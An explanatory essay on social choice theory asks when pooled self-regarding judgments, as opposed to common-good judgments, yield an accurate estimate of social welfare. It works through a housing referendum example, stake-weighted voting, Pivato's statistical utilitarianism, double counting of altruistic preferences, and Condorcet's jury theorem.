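# When self-regarding individual judgments aggregate into an accurate estimate of social welfare

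## What people can be asked, and what an estimate of social welfare is

Social welfare is a measure of how well a group of people fares. Nobody can observe it directly, so governments and researchers estimate it from what individuals tell them in votes, surveys and ratings. People can give two kinds of judgment in their answers. A self-regarding judgment is a person's assessment of how an outcome affects that person alone, while a common-good judgment is an assessment of how it affects everyone concerned. Social choice theory is the study of how individual preferences and judgments combine into collective decisions, and its theorists have studied since the eighteenth century what can be learned from pooling many such answers.

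Suppose a city of 100 residents votes on whether to allow taller apartment buildings. Ten are renters whom rising rents may force out of their homes, and each gains 100 if the measure passes. The other ninety own their homes and fear that new housing will lower their property values, and each loses 1 if it passes. These numbers are utilities, which measure how well an outcome serves a person's interests. Everybody votes for whatever is better for them, so the measure fails by 90 votes to 10, even though the renters would have gained 1,000 in total and the owners would have lost only 90.

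The example comes from *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, by Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, who modelled it on a dispute over building heights in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They note that the exact figures matter little. The trouble arises whenever a minority has far more to gain or lose than the majority and too few votes to win, and they suggest wheelchair ramps and masking rules as other likely cases. All hundred votes in the referendum were correct self-regarding judgments, but the worse option still won a majority.

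### Two questions behind one ballot

A resident can ask "is this good for me?" or "is this good for all of us?" The measure fails 90 to 10 if all hundred residents answer the first question correctly, but passes 100 to 0 if they all answer the second correctly, because owners and renters alike can see that the total gain of 1,000 is more than the total loss of 90. In *Democracy and the Common Good*, Berndt Rasmussen (2013) similarly distinguishes voters with a correct view of a common standard, who would all choose the same option, from voters with a correct view of their own interests, who may still split.

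A hundred self-regarding judgments describe a hundred different quantities, one for each person's life, so they have to be added to get the total. It makes sense to average a hundred common-good judgments, because they are all estimates of the same quantity.

Nobody can tell from a ballot which question the voter answered. Suppose the ninety owners do consider everyone's good, but believe that a renter would gain only 5. They compare a total gain of 50 with a total loss of 90 and vote no, the renters vote yes, and the measure fails 90 to 10 as before. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), an exchange about Rousseau's *Social Contract*, discusses the same problem. A choice between two states of affairs does not settle what judgment a vote expresses, since "this is in the common interest" and "this is in my faction's interest" can lead to the same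 vote. Rousseau complained that a man who sells his vote is "answering a different question from the one he was asked."

Some voters may also answer one of the two questions while the rest answer the other. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff imagined a group in which option x serves 40 percent of the members and option y serves 60 percent. The 40 percent vote for their own interest. The 60 percent vote for what they think is the majority's interest, but a fifth of them get it wrong, so x wins with 52 percent. Wolff blamed the mixture of motives. Berndt Rasmussen answered with a second group, in which everyone votes from self-interest, a fifth of the 60 percent misjudge what is good for them, and x again wins with 52 percent. She seems right to conclude that the mistakes, rather than the mixture of motives, cause the wrong result in both groups. But the two groups produce the same vote totals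 from different questions, so an observer who saw only the totals could not tell which group had voted.

A single voter can also blend the questions. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives each voter a level of public spirit, which is the weight from 0 to 1 that the voter puts on the group's average utility. The remaining weight goes on the voter's own utility. In the housing referendum, the average is 10 if the measure passes and 0.9 if it fails. An owner with public spirit γ therefore values passage at 10γ and defeat at (1 − γ) + 0.9γ. The owner switches to yes once γ exceeds about 0.1, so owners with weights of 0 and 0.09 both vote no.

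Kendall and Matsusaka (2025), in *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, tried to separate the motives statistically. In their example, a landslide for a property tax to pay for levees could mean either that the tax suits most voters individually or that most voters think the town needs protection from floods. They fitted a model to 168 California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020, using how votes moved together across issues after allowing for ideology, and estimated that 74 percent of voters gave the common good substantial weight. The estimate depends on the assumption that moderate proposals are more common than extreme ones, without which a landslide remains ambiguous. They also define the common good narrowly, as a payoff that moves all voters in the same direction. The figure is therefore evidence that Californians look beyond their own position, but weaker evidence that they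 add up other people's gains and losses, as an owner in the housing referendum would have to do.

The obvious remedy is to ask one of the questions explicitly. In *Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences*, Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues (2025) asked the British public both questions in nearly identical form. Respondents chose repeatedly between two life situations that differed in health, loneliness, money, employment, housing and neighbourhood safety. In one survey, 1,020 people chose for themselves. In the other, 3,009 people said which situation policy makers should bring about for a group of people living in the UK. The researchers then estimated how much household spending money respondents would give up for each improvement. They found no significant difference between the surveys for physical health, emotional problems, loneliness or safety,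 but the answers differed for employment and housing quality. People choosing for themselves preferred being out of work and not looking for it, as in retirement, to caring for a sick or disabled relative, while people choosing for others had the opposite preference.

People asked to judge for society may still answer for themselves. In six pilot interviews on the social version of the question, some participants talked about their own retirement or illness, and the researchers could not tell which perspective they were taking. The researchers added reminders to the instructions, but even in the final surveys, 15 percent of those choosing for others were unsure of their responses, compared with 9 percent of those choosing for themselves.

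A further difficulty, which better instructions would not remove, is that people's own interests are hard to separate from their opinions about society. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow distinguished a person's "tastes", which concern that person's own consumption, from "values", which add standards of equity and the like, but he conceded that the boundary is blurred. People enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn much as they enjoy their own. If an owner dislikes the look of a tower three streets away, that dislike is hard to classify, because it lowers the owner's own welfare and is also an opinion about how the city should look.

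### Utility, social welfare and stakes

A utility of 100 can mean different things under different theories of well-being. Berndt Rasmussen sorts the philosophical theories into three families. Hedonists count pleasure and pain, desire theorists count the fulfilment of (suitably informed) desires, and objective list theorists count goods such as health, knowledge and friendship. The sums in the housing referendum work on any of these theories, provided that one unit represents the same amount of well-being for a renter as for an owner. This is a strong assumption, and Arrow did not make it. He assumed that utility "is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics" and used only orders of preference.

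Granted the proviso, the social welfare of an option *a* for *n* people is the sum of their utilities:

sw(*a*) = u₁(*a*) + u₂(*a*) + … + uₙ(*a*)

Passage scores 10 × 100 = 1,000 and defeat scores 90 × 1 = 90. Dividing by the 100 residents gives averages of 10 and 0.9, which rank the options in the same order as the totals, provided both options affect the same people.

The plain sum counts each unit equally, whoever receives it. Prioritarians instead give extra weight to the utility of people who are worse off. This doesn't change the verdict on the referendum as it stands, because the renters are the worse-off group and their side already has the higher total. But if each renter stood to gain only 8, the plain sum would favour defeat by 90 to 80. A prioritarian who counts each unit for a renter one and a half times would get 120 for passage, which reverses the result. Two people can therefore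 agree on every resident's utility but disagree about social welfare, and surveying residents about their own lives can't resolve that disagreement.

A person's stakes are how much they stand to gain or lose from the choice, whichever option they favour. A renter's stakes are 100 and an owner's are 1. With three or more options, stakes can be measured in more than one way. Flanigan and colleagues ask whether a voter with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 has higher stakes than a voter with 1, 0 and 0. The two voters have equal stakes if stakes are the gap between the best and worst options, but the first voter's are twice as high if stakes are the sum of utilities. Berndt Rasmussen devotes most of her thesis to a rule that gives people votes in proportion to their stakes.

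How much a pollster can learn about people's stakes depends on the form of their answers. Ordinal answers give only an order of preference ("I would rather the measure passed"), while cardinal answers also give amounts ("passage is worth 100 to me"). *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* illustrates the difference with three options. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z has not said whether the first preference is stronger than the second. A yes-or-no ballot is ordinal, so a renter who would gain 100 fills it in the same way as one who would gain 0.01. The referendum lost a factor of about eleven this way (1,000 divided by 90). Theorists define a voting rule's distortion as the worst such ratio it permits.

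### Independent and shared error

So far we have assumed that the residents know their own interests. Real people misjudge them, and the effect on a total depends on whether their mistakes are similar.

Suppose that instead of holding a ballot, the city asks each resident how much they would gain or lose. Each of the ninety owners would lose 1, but every answer is wrong by 2, with an equal chance of being too high or too low. About half therefore report a loss of 3 and about half report a gain of 1. If the halves are exactly equal, the answers add up to the true total loss of 90, even though every answer is wrong. Usually the halves are slightly unequal and the total is off by about 19. In a city a hundred times as large, the total would be off by about 190, but the true loss would be 9,000, so the error falls from about a fifth of the total to about a fiftieth. Mistakes that differ at random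 between people in this way are called independent errors, and they cancel in a large group.

If a leaflet convinces every owner that they will lose 3, the owners' answers add up to 270, three times the truth. In the larger city they add up to 27,000, also three times the truth. This is shared error, in which many people are wrong in the same direction, and asking more people does not correct it. Shared error does not always change the decision, and here 270 is still well below the renters' 1,000. If the leaflet had convinced owners that they would lose 12 each, their total would be 1,080 and the pooled answers would favour the wrong option.

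When people judge the common good, their own interests are an obvious source of shared error. On one reading that Estlund and colleagues offer, Rousseau expected people to lean towards their private interest and hoped that opposite leanings would offset each other in a large electorate. In the housing referendum, ninety people lean one way and ten the other, so most of the bias remains. Condorcet thought that a voter who does worse than chance must be prejudiced in some way. According to the same exchange, votes become less independent when one person votes a certain way just because another does, but not when one person persuades another with an argument. Discussion between neighbours is therefore not a problem in itself, although a bad argument that persuades everyone will still produce shared error.

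### What "accurate" can mean

An estimate of social welfare can be accurate in three senses, and adding a third option to the ballot shows how they differ. Suppose the city could also allow mid-rise buildings, worth 60 to each renter and 0.5 to each owner on the same scale as before. Social welfare is then 1,000 for tall buildings, 645 for mid-rise and 90 for the present limit.

In the least demanding sense, an estimate is accurate if it identifies the best option. A survey that put tall buildings at 1,000, the present limit at 700 and mid-rise at 645 would pass this test, which is all the city needs for a single decision. Berndt Rasmussen relaxes the test slightly for voters who sometimes err, requiring only that the rule select the best option with certainty or near certainty.

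Ranking all the options correctly is harder, and the same survey gets the ranking wrong. This error matters if a court rules out the tallest buildings, because the city would then keep its present limit and forgo the 555 units of welfare that mid-rise would have brought. Arrow's standard for social choice applies to such rankings. It requires society to have a consistent order of all the alternatives, but nobody has to assign a measured quantity to any of them.

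Estimating the amount of welfare requires more than ranking the options correctly. A survey that returned 300, 200 and 100 for tall, mid-rise and present heights would rank them correctly but could still mislead a city that can fund either the housing plan or a clinic that would add 400. The survey puts the gain from tall buildings at 200, which makes the clinic look better, but the true gain is 910. Health services also need to know the size of a gain, not just the order of preference, when they weigh the value of an outcome against its cost.

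There are three views on what to ask people in order to estimate social welfare. One is that people know their own lives best, so the way to estimate it is to add up their self-regarding judgments, taking each person's stakes into account. Another is that people should judge everyone's good, because someone who considers only their own life leaves out the effects on others, and a large group's mistakes about the common good may cancel out. The sceptical view is that neither set of pooled answers measures welfare, because people share errors about themselves as well as about others, and their answers may have no common unit.

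## The case for pooling what people say about their own lives

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, defined a community's interest as the sum of its members' interests. If he was right, a community can act in its own interest even if no member understands that interest as a whole. Each member only has to know their own interest, which Bentham thought people usually know better than a legislator does.

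His ally James Mill used this to argue for extending the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *James Mill*, Mill held that each person is the best judge of their own interests, and perhaps the only one. He also held that the public interest is the sum of all individual interests except "sinister" ones, such as a ruling class's interest in living at other people's expense. A government that denies some people the vote therefore loses information about part of the sum. Mill's Whig opponents replied that representatives elected by the few could look after the many. Mill distrusted such representatives' motives as well as their knowledge, and he thought people were the best guardians of their own interests partly because they couldn't rely on anyone else. Liberty Fund's *James Mill on the “sinister interests” of those who wield political power* reproduces a passage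 in which he predicts that a man with power over others will make them "the abject instruments of his will".

Even Condorcet, who was pessimistic about large assemblies of uneducated voters, trusted them with some self-regarding judgments. In a passage that Estlund and colleagues quote, he would let them decide questions of security, liberty and property, on which "a direct personal interest can adequately enlighten all minds". His claim is narrower than Mill's because it covers only decisions whose effects people can easily see in their own lives.

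The Whig historian Macaulay wrote the best-known reply to Mill, which was published in the *Edinburgh Review* in March 1829 and reprinted in *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*. He objected to Mill's deducing politics from a few axioms about human nature, and warned that "a fallacy may lurk in a syllogism as well as in a metaphor". He argued that the axiom that people pursue their own interest is false if it means they are always selfish, and implies nothing about how to govern them if it means only that they do what they choose. He also granted the axiom for the sake of argument and drew the unwelcome conclusion that a poor majority with the vote would plunder the rich.

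That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to count self-regarding votes, but it arises because a ballot leaves out how much each voter gains or loses. Suppose ninety poor people would gain 1 each by seizing the property of ten rich people, who would lose 100 each. This is the housing referendum with the gains and losses reversed, and the majority again gets its way, even though the seizure would lower the total by 910. If the ninety gained 20 each, the seizure would add 800 to the total, and a consistent Benthamite would have to approve of it unless its later effects changed the sum. Macaulay did expect such effects, and thought that future generations would bear many of them.

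In *Rights and Majorities*, Jeremy Waldron (1990) named two ways of interpreting a vote after Bentham and Rousseau. A Benthamite vote is a self-regarding judgment, and counting such votes roughly measures total satisfaction. A Rousseauian vote is a judgment about the common good, such as Waldron's imagined vote to lower California's speed limit because saving lives matters more than fast cars. A commuter who votes against the lower limit because it would add ten minutes to the drive to work casts a Benthamite vote.

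Waldron also distinguishes people's reasons for voting as they do from officials' reasons for carrying out the result. The Benthamite position relies on this distinction. The commuter needs no opinion about what is good for California, but the officials who act on the count need some reason to think that it measures welfare. According to Estlund's dissertation, *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting*, social choice theorists typically assume that officials have such a reason. They assume that voters express narrowly self-interested preferences and that a proper method of aggregation turns these into the outcome with the most utility. Estlund rejects this account of voting. It can work, even in principle, only if such a method exists.

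### Weighting votes by stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. They prove, using only addition, that a majority vote weighted this way ranks options by social welfare.

A group is choosing between two options, x and y. Person i's stakes are how much i's utility differs between them, |uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)|. Everyone receives votes in proportion to their stakes (say, one vote per unit of utility) and casts them all for the option better for them.

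1. The votes for x come from the people who are better off with x, so they add up to the total that those people would gain from having x instead of y.
2. The votes for y come from the people who are better off with y, so they add up to the total that those people would lose from having x instead of y.
3. The lead of x over y is the first total minus the second, which is the sum of uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) over the whole group.
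4. That sum equals sw(x) − sw(y), the difference in social welfare.

Option x therefore wins exactly when its social welfare is higher, and the vote ties exactly when the two options are equally good. People who are equally well off either way get no votes, but they contribute nothing to the difference in social welfare.

In the housing referendum, each renter would have 100 votes and each owner 1. The measure, which failed 90 to 10 on an ordinary ballot, would pass 1,000 to 90. The margin of 910 equals the welfare that the measure would add.

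If there are more than two options, the city has to work out the weights separately for each pair. The mid-rise option from earlier is worth 60 to a renter and 0.5 to an owner, so a renter would have 40 votes in the choice between tall and mid-rise buildings and 60 in the choice between mid-rise and the present limit. Tall beats mid-rise by 400 to 45, and mid-rise beats the present limit by 600 to 45. The margins are 355 and 555, which add up to the 910 by which tall buildings beat the present limit.

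Each person's weight must vary from question to question. Suppose one more resident would lose 700 from tall buildings, which would permanently shade their home, but only 1 from mid-rise. If the city gave this resident 700 votes on every question, mid-rise would lose to the present limit by 745 to 600. With the correct weight of 1 on that question, mid-rise would win by 600 to 46.

Because the margins add up, the weighted vote can't go round in a circle, as an ordinary majority vote sometimes does. Berndt Rasmussen gives the example of three friends who are deciding whether to cook, go to a restaurant or order food. Each gets 2 units from their favourite option, 1 from the next and 0 from the last:

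| | Abby | Beth | Charlie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Restaurant | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Order food | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The friends prefer cooking to the restaurant, the restaurant to ordering, and ordering to cooking, each by two votes to one. Under the weighted rule, all three pairs are tied, which is correct because every option has a total of 3.

Weights also help when a group votes on several issues in turn. Another of Berndt Rasmussen's examples is a pub whose customers form three equal factions. One desperately wants to watch the football, another can't stand an entrance fee, and the third is allergic to smoke. On each issue the other two factions slightly prefer the opposite, so the majority votes to show golf, charge at the door and allow smoking, and nobody comes. If votes were weighted by stakes, and each faction had a stake of 10 on its own issue and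 1 on each of the others, each would win its own issue by 10 to 2.

The theorem also holds for standards other than the plain sum of utilities. Brighouse and Fleurbaey state it for a prioritarian standard, which transforms everyone's utility so that gains to people who are worse off count for more, then measures stakes on the transformed scale. In the version of the referendum where each renter would gain only 8, switching from plain to prioritarian weights can reverse the result even though the residents fill in the same ballots. Berndt Rasmussen extends the method to people who only want to keep as many others as possible above some minimum standard of living. They would give one vote to each person the decision would move across that line and none to anyone else.

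Precise weights of this kind are unusual, but rough ones are common. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election gives zero weight to most of the world's population, on the assumption that a town's or country's decisions mainly affect its residents. Shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own. One person, one vote is the special case in which everyone has equal stakes, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider a reasonable approximation for national elections.

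Abstention can also partly replace weights, if people with little at stake don't vote. In one of their examples, a 40 percent minority with high stakes wins if all of its members vote and turnout among the other 60 percent is below two thirds. But in the housing referendum, turnout among the owners would have to fall below about 11 percent, so abstention is a poor substitute for weights when the minority is small.

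### What a vote adds when the stakes are known

Knowing every resident's stakes would not let a city work out the result without a vote because, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue, stakes measure how much a decision matters to a person but not whether it helps or harms them. Suppose the city knows that the building rules matter 100 to each of the ten renters and 1 to each of the ninety owners, and that the owners are all opposed. It does not know how many renters would benefit from new flats and how many would lose their homes to the builders. If six would benefit, the measure passes by 600 to 490. If only five would, it fails by 590 to 500, even though everyone's stakes are the same.

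The reply is good when a planner can tell that a decision matters to people but not which outcome they would prefer. Someone who lives beside a proposed road clearly has a lot at stake, but may support it for the quicker journeys or oppose it because of the noise. The reply is weaker when the evidence that shows how much a decision matters to people also shows which outcome they would prefer. If a city learned about the renters' stakes by studying how eviction would harm them, it would have little need to ask for their preference.

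Planners rarely know stakes exactly, but Berndt Rasmussen mentions estimating them from where people live, what they do for work and how much money they have. A planner could also let people cast as many ballots as they liked, but make each one tedious to fill in. The number of ballots each person cast would measure their stakes only if everyone valued their time equally. Once a planner has fixed the weights for a choice between two options, voters have no reason to lie about which one they prefer. But they have a reason to exaggerate their stakes if the planner asks about them, so Berndt Rasmussen suggests using research into how policies affect different groups instead of voters' own assessments.

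The theorem assumes that everyone votes in their own interest, and many people don't. Berndt Rasmussen shows that the better option still wins if some voters instead correctly support whatever is best for everyone. When a self-interested voter becomes one of these voters, their vote either stays where it was or moves to the better option. If thirty of the ninety owners voted for the housing measure out of concern for everyone's good, it would pass by 1,030 to 60 instead of 1,000 to 90. The decision would still be right, but the margin would grow to 970 and no longer measure the gain in welfare.

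Concern for only some other people is more dangerous. Berndt Rasmussen describes a voter with a deciding vote who sides with their family against both their own interest and the common good. In the housing referendum, suppose five of the renters have parents who own homes, and vote no out of loyalty to them. Their 500 votes move to the other side, and the measure fails 590 to 500. The renters received those 500 votes because of their own stakes, but used them to support the interests of owners, who already have votes of their own.

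### Noisy reports in a large population

A planner could ask people how much each option is worth to them and average the answers, instead of holding a weighted vote. The answers will contain mistakes, and one person's 10 may not mean the same as another's. Pivato (2013) proved in *Statistical utilitarianism* that the average can still lead the planner to the best option, or one nearly as good, if the population is large and the mistakes meet certain conditions.

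Let uᵢ(a) be the utility of option a to person i on that person's own scale. A positive number cᵢ converts this scale into a common unit, much as an exchange rate converts a currency. With I people, the true average welfare of the option is

U(a) = (1/I) × the sum of cᵢuᵢ(a) over everyone.

The planner knows neither cᵢ nor uᵢ(a), and has only a report, vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) + εᵢ(a), in which εᵢ(a) is the person's error. The planner averages the reports for each option and chooses the option with the highest average. Pivato makes these assumptions:

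- The conversion rates cᵢ are independent between people, with an expected value of 1 and a variance below some limit σ_c².
- The errors for any one option are independent between people, with an expected value of 0 and a variance of at most σ_ε². They are also independent of the conversion rates.
- Utilities are not too extreme. For every option, the average of uᵢ(a)² across the population is below some number M².

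Under these assumptions, the average report for an option is as likely to differ from the truth in a large population as a sample mean is to differ from what it estimates: the expected difference is zero, and its variance is at most (M²σ_c² + σ_ε²)/I, which shrinks as the population grows. The planner can lose more than δ in average welfare only if the reports understate the best option by more than δ/2 or overstate the chosen one by more than δ/2. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, puts a ceiling on the probability of each mistake. To keep the overall probability below p, Pivato calculates that a population of the following size is enough:

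I(δ, p) = 8(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²) / (pδ²)

In his example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, M is 5, the conversion rates have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 5. The planner will accept a loss of 0.2, which is 1.1 percent of the range of 18, and wants a 99 percent probability of staying within it. The formula gives 8 × (25 × 1 + 5) / (0.01 × 0.04) = 600,000 people. Halving the acceptable loss would require four times as many.

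The figure is correct for a choice between two options but too low for more. The winning option is more likely than the others to have had errors in its favor, so the guarantee has to cover every option that might have won. With m options, the same method requires m/2 times as many people, or 3 million for ten options. Chebyshev's inequality gives a very conservative bound, however, because it allows for errors with any distribution. If the averages follow a bell curve, as they usually do in large populations, about 16,000 people are enough for two options.

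The formula can also be used to compare the two kinds of ignorance. Suppose a larger city has the same proportions of renters and owners as in the housing referendum, and each person's report is wrong by 2 in a random direction. If the planner knew the conversion rates, the formula would require about 40 people for a 99 percent chance of choosing correctly. If the rates had a variance of 1, it would require about 9,700. The second number is much larger because a mistaken conversion rate multiplies a renter's whole gain of 100, while a reporting error changes the report by only 2.

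The theorem does not cover shared errors, such as those of owners misled by a leaflet, because these errors do not average to zero. Pivato himself cites evidence that people's beliefs about their own happiness are systematically biased, which fits poorly with the assumption that errors average out.

The assumption about conversion rates is just as important. People who know that a planner will average their answers have a reason to exaggerate. As a partial remedy, Pivato suggests rescaling each person's answers so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. Only the conversion rate then reflects how much that person has at stake. In the housing referendum, rescaling gives each resident one point for the option they prefer, and the measure fails by 90 to 10 as before. The true rates are 100 for renters and 1 for owners, so the two groups' expected rates differ, and a planner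 who doesn't know this can't correct for it. Random differences in stakes between individuals do little harm in a large population, but if one side has more at stake on average, the planner still needs something like Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights.

### Counting each gain once

Most people care about somebody else, and a sum of self-regarding judgments can go wrong if that concern affects their answers. Suppose a project would give A a gain of 10 and B and C a loss of 6 each. The total is 10 − 6 − 6 = −2, so the project lowers social welfare. But if B is fond of A and counts A's gain as B's own, B reports 10 − 6 = 4, and the total becomes 10 + 4 − 6 = +8. The total is higher only because A's gain is counted twice, not because anyone's life goes better.

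The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave this as a reason to leave such concern out. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what one will enjoy oneself, from external preferences, about what other people should get. He imagined a community choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, in which some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the community counts their wishes, swimmers benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own. Dworkin worried even more about hostile external preferences. If a community counts a racist's wish that black people should have less, what black people receive depends partly on how much others despise them.

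The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a preference-based utilitarianism, at first excluded only antisocial preferences such as envy and malice. He later excluded all external preferences, including kind ones, because counting them gives extra influence to people with many well-wishers.

Theodore Bergstrom, another economist, studied the same problem in benefit-cost analysis, where officials compare what people would pay for a project with what it costs. Suppose a park would cost two neighbours 6 each in tax and is worth 5 to each of them. The total benefit of 10 is less than the cost of 12. Suppose each neighbour also cares half as much about the other's welfare as about their own. The park is still a bad idea, because a neighbour who is glad that the other enjoys the park should also be sorry about the other's tax bill. Each neighbour loses 1 directly and another 0.5 out of sympathy,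 so the total is −3. An official who adds half of the other's enjoyment to each valuation but ignores sympathy over the tax gets 7.5 for each neighbour, or 15 in total, and builds the park by mistake. Bergstrom showed that, under fairly general conditions, private benefits and costs are the right ones to compare when altruists care about other people's welfare as those people themselves see it.

The park example works because the neighbours care about each other equally. In general, if people add a share of others' gains to their own answers, a person's gain counts once in their own answer and again, in part, in the answer of everyone who cares about them. Suppose everyone in a group of n people adds the same fraction α of everybody else's gain or loss. Each person's gain then counts 1 + α(n − 1) times, so

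total of the answers = [1 + α(n − 1)] × true total.

If α is positive, the factor in brackets is positive too, so the total keeps its sign. If α is one half in the project with A, B and C, A reports 10 − 6 = 4, while B and C each report −6 + 2 = −4. The total is −4, twice the true figure of −2. If α is 1, all three report −2, which is the project's effect on the whole group. Their answers are then common-good judgments, and averaging them gives the true total.

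Equal concern therefore inflates the amounts without changing which option wins. In a city of 100, the total would almost double if people gave each other resident's gain one hundredth of the weight of their own. But real concern is unequal, so a survey that included everyone's sympathies would favour the interests of popular people. Someone with five devoted friends could count six times, while a recluse counted once. Asking people only about themselves avoids this.

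B's sympathy for A can still matter, however, because B may be happier when A does well, and that happiness is part of B's own life. Suppose B's pleasure in A's success is worth 3. B's net loss is then 3 instead of 6, and the true total is 10 − 3 − 6 = +1. Leaving out the pleasure would give a total of −2 and make a worthwhile project look harmful. B should therefore count the pleasure of 3, but not A's gain of 10.

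How well the reply works depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist automatically counts B's pleasure as part of B's welfare. A desire theorist has more difficulty, because if B wants A to flourish, A's success fulfils B's desire even if B never hears of it. To avoid double counting, desire theorists must therefore count only B's desires about B's own life towards B's welfare.

The reply also applies to unpleasant feelings. If B's joy at A's success counts, then so does the distress of a neighbour who can't bear to see A succeed, and a hedonist has no obvious way to count only the joy. Harsanyi's earlier rule would allow this, but it relies on a moral judgment about which feelings deserve to count, and asking people about their own lives cannot supply that judgment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept the need for one. They measure stakes by a theory of justice that specifies what people's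 interests are, and under their principle a person does not gain votes merely by feeling strongly about an issue.

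## The case for asking people about everyone's good

Bentham treated the common interest as the sum of private interests. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the two could differ. In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of his *Social Contract* (1762), he contrasted the general will, which "considers only the common interest", with the will of all, which is "no more than a sum of particular wills". A count of self-regarding votes measures something like the will of all. Rousseau wanted each citizen to judge whether a proposed law was in the common interest, and he expected the count of those judgments to show whether it was.

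Rousseau added that the general will remains once the private "pluses and minuses" cancel. Suppose a flood wall would make 100 residents safer, a benefit worth 2 to each. Thirty of them would also lose 5 each because the wall blocks their view, and another thirty would gain 5 each by selling land to the builders. The private effects cancel, leaving a total of 200 from the safety everyone shares. But if sixty residents lost their view and nobody sold any land, the total would be 200 − 300 = −100. Rousseau could still say that the wall serves the one interest all residents share, while a utilitarian would say that the town is better off without it. People's judgments of the common good therefore estimate social welfare only if they include the lost views.

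Rousseau distrusted self-regarding votes because they leave out most of the harm a selfish choice does. In *That the General Will Is Indestructible*, he describes a man whose share in a public misfortune seems negligible to him compared with his private gain. Suppose a tax exemption is worth 10 to one of a city's 100 residents and costs every resident 1. That resident gains 9 overall and supports it, although the city loses 90. Adding up self-regarding judgments would still give the right total if everyone answered, because the other 99 residents would each report a loss of 1. It would fail if the losses were too small for people to notice, or fell on people who weren't asked.

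John Stuart Mill disagreed with his father James about what a vote is for. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that a vote gives its holder power over other people, so voters hold it in trust and must use it for the public good, as a juror must. If votes were for the voter's own benefit, he argued, there would be no reason to blame anyone for selling theirs. He opposed the secret ballot because he thought it encouraged people to vote for their private advantage. He believed everyone should have a voice in matters that directly interest them, but he wanted the better educated to have extra votes.

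Mill's argument concerns what voters owe one another and doesn't establish that their opinions about the public good are accurate. Epistemic theories of democracy, a label from the philosopher Joshua Cohen, address accuracy by treating votes as evidence about the public good. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, attribute three ideas to Rousseau: there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and a vote of their assembly is the most reliable way to find it, provided that they are trying to find it. They find the same ideas in a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

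### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It makes these assumptions:

- One option is correct, by a standard that does not depend on how people vote.
- Each voter has the same probability p of judging correctly, and p is more than one half.
- Everyone votes for the option they judge to be correct.
- The voters' errors are independent. Once we know which option is correct, one person's vote tells us nothing more about another's.

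For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. Berndt Rasmussen gives figures of 73 percent for nine such voters, 85 percent for 25 and more than 99.9 percent for 250. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the same arithmetic makes a large majority almost certainly wrong.

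Critics have questioned whether political questions have correct answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of such an answer the jury theorem's main metaphysical assumption. According to *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Rousseau did not make this assumption, because he thought that the majority's opinion determines what the general will is. That may be a good reason not to interpret Rousseau through Condorcet, but it matters less for estimates of social welfare. As Berndt Rasmussen points out, a group can vote on whether its members' average height is below 1.70 metres. The answer depends on the members but not on their votes, and the same is true of the sum of their well-being, if such a sum exists.

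She also mentions the easily missed assumption that voters must be equally reliable whichever option is correct. Suppose people who are wary of change are right 80 percent of the time when the present law is better, but only 40 percent of the time when a reform is better. They may look 60 percent reliable on average, but 101 of them voting by majority rule would approve a worthwhile reform only about 2 percent of the time.

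Later versions of the theorem allow some voters to be more reliable than others, as long as their average reliability is high enough. A hypothetical city of 10,000 has the same proportions of renters and owners as in the housing referendum, and everyone tries to judge the common good. If the renters always see that tall buildings are better, while each owner sees it only 46 percent of the time, the average is 51.4 percent. The measure then passes more than 99 percent of the time, although nine voters in ten do worse than a coin toss. In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the average is above 50 percent. Berndt Rasmussen cites a group of three in which one member is always right and the others are each right 28 percent of the time. Their average is 52 percent, but their majority is right only 48 percent of the time.

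Independence is harder to secure. If everyone copies a leader who is right 60 percent of the time, the group is right 60 percent of the time, however large it is. Factions do less damage. In their exchange with Estlund, Grofman and Feld calculate that if nine voters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 73 percent of the time. This drops to 68 percent if five of them agree to vote as a bloc, following the majority among the five. Estlund thinks Rousseau had a worse problem in mind. Members of a faction vote on what is good for the faction, and when voters address different questions, "there is no pooling of wisdom".

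Shared evidence also makes votes dependent, even if the voters never meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* therefore distinguishes the claim that larger groups are more reliable from the claim that huge groups are infallible. The first can be true without the second, because adding voters does not correct the errors they share.

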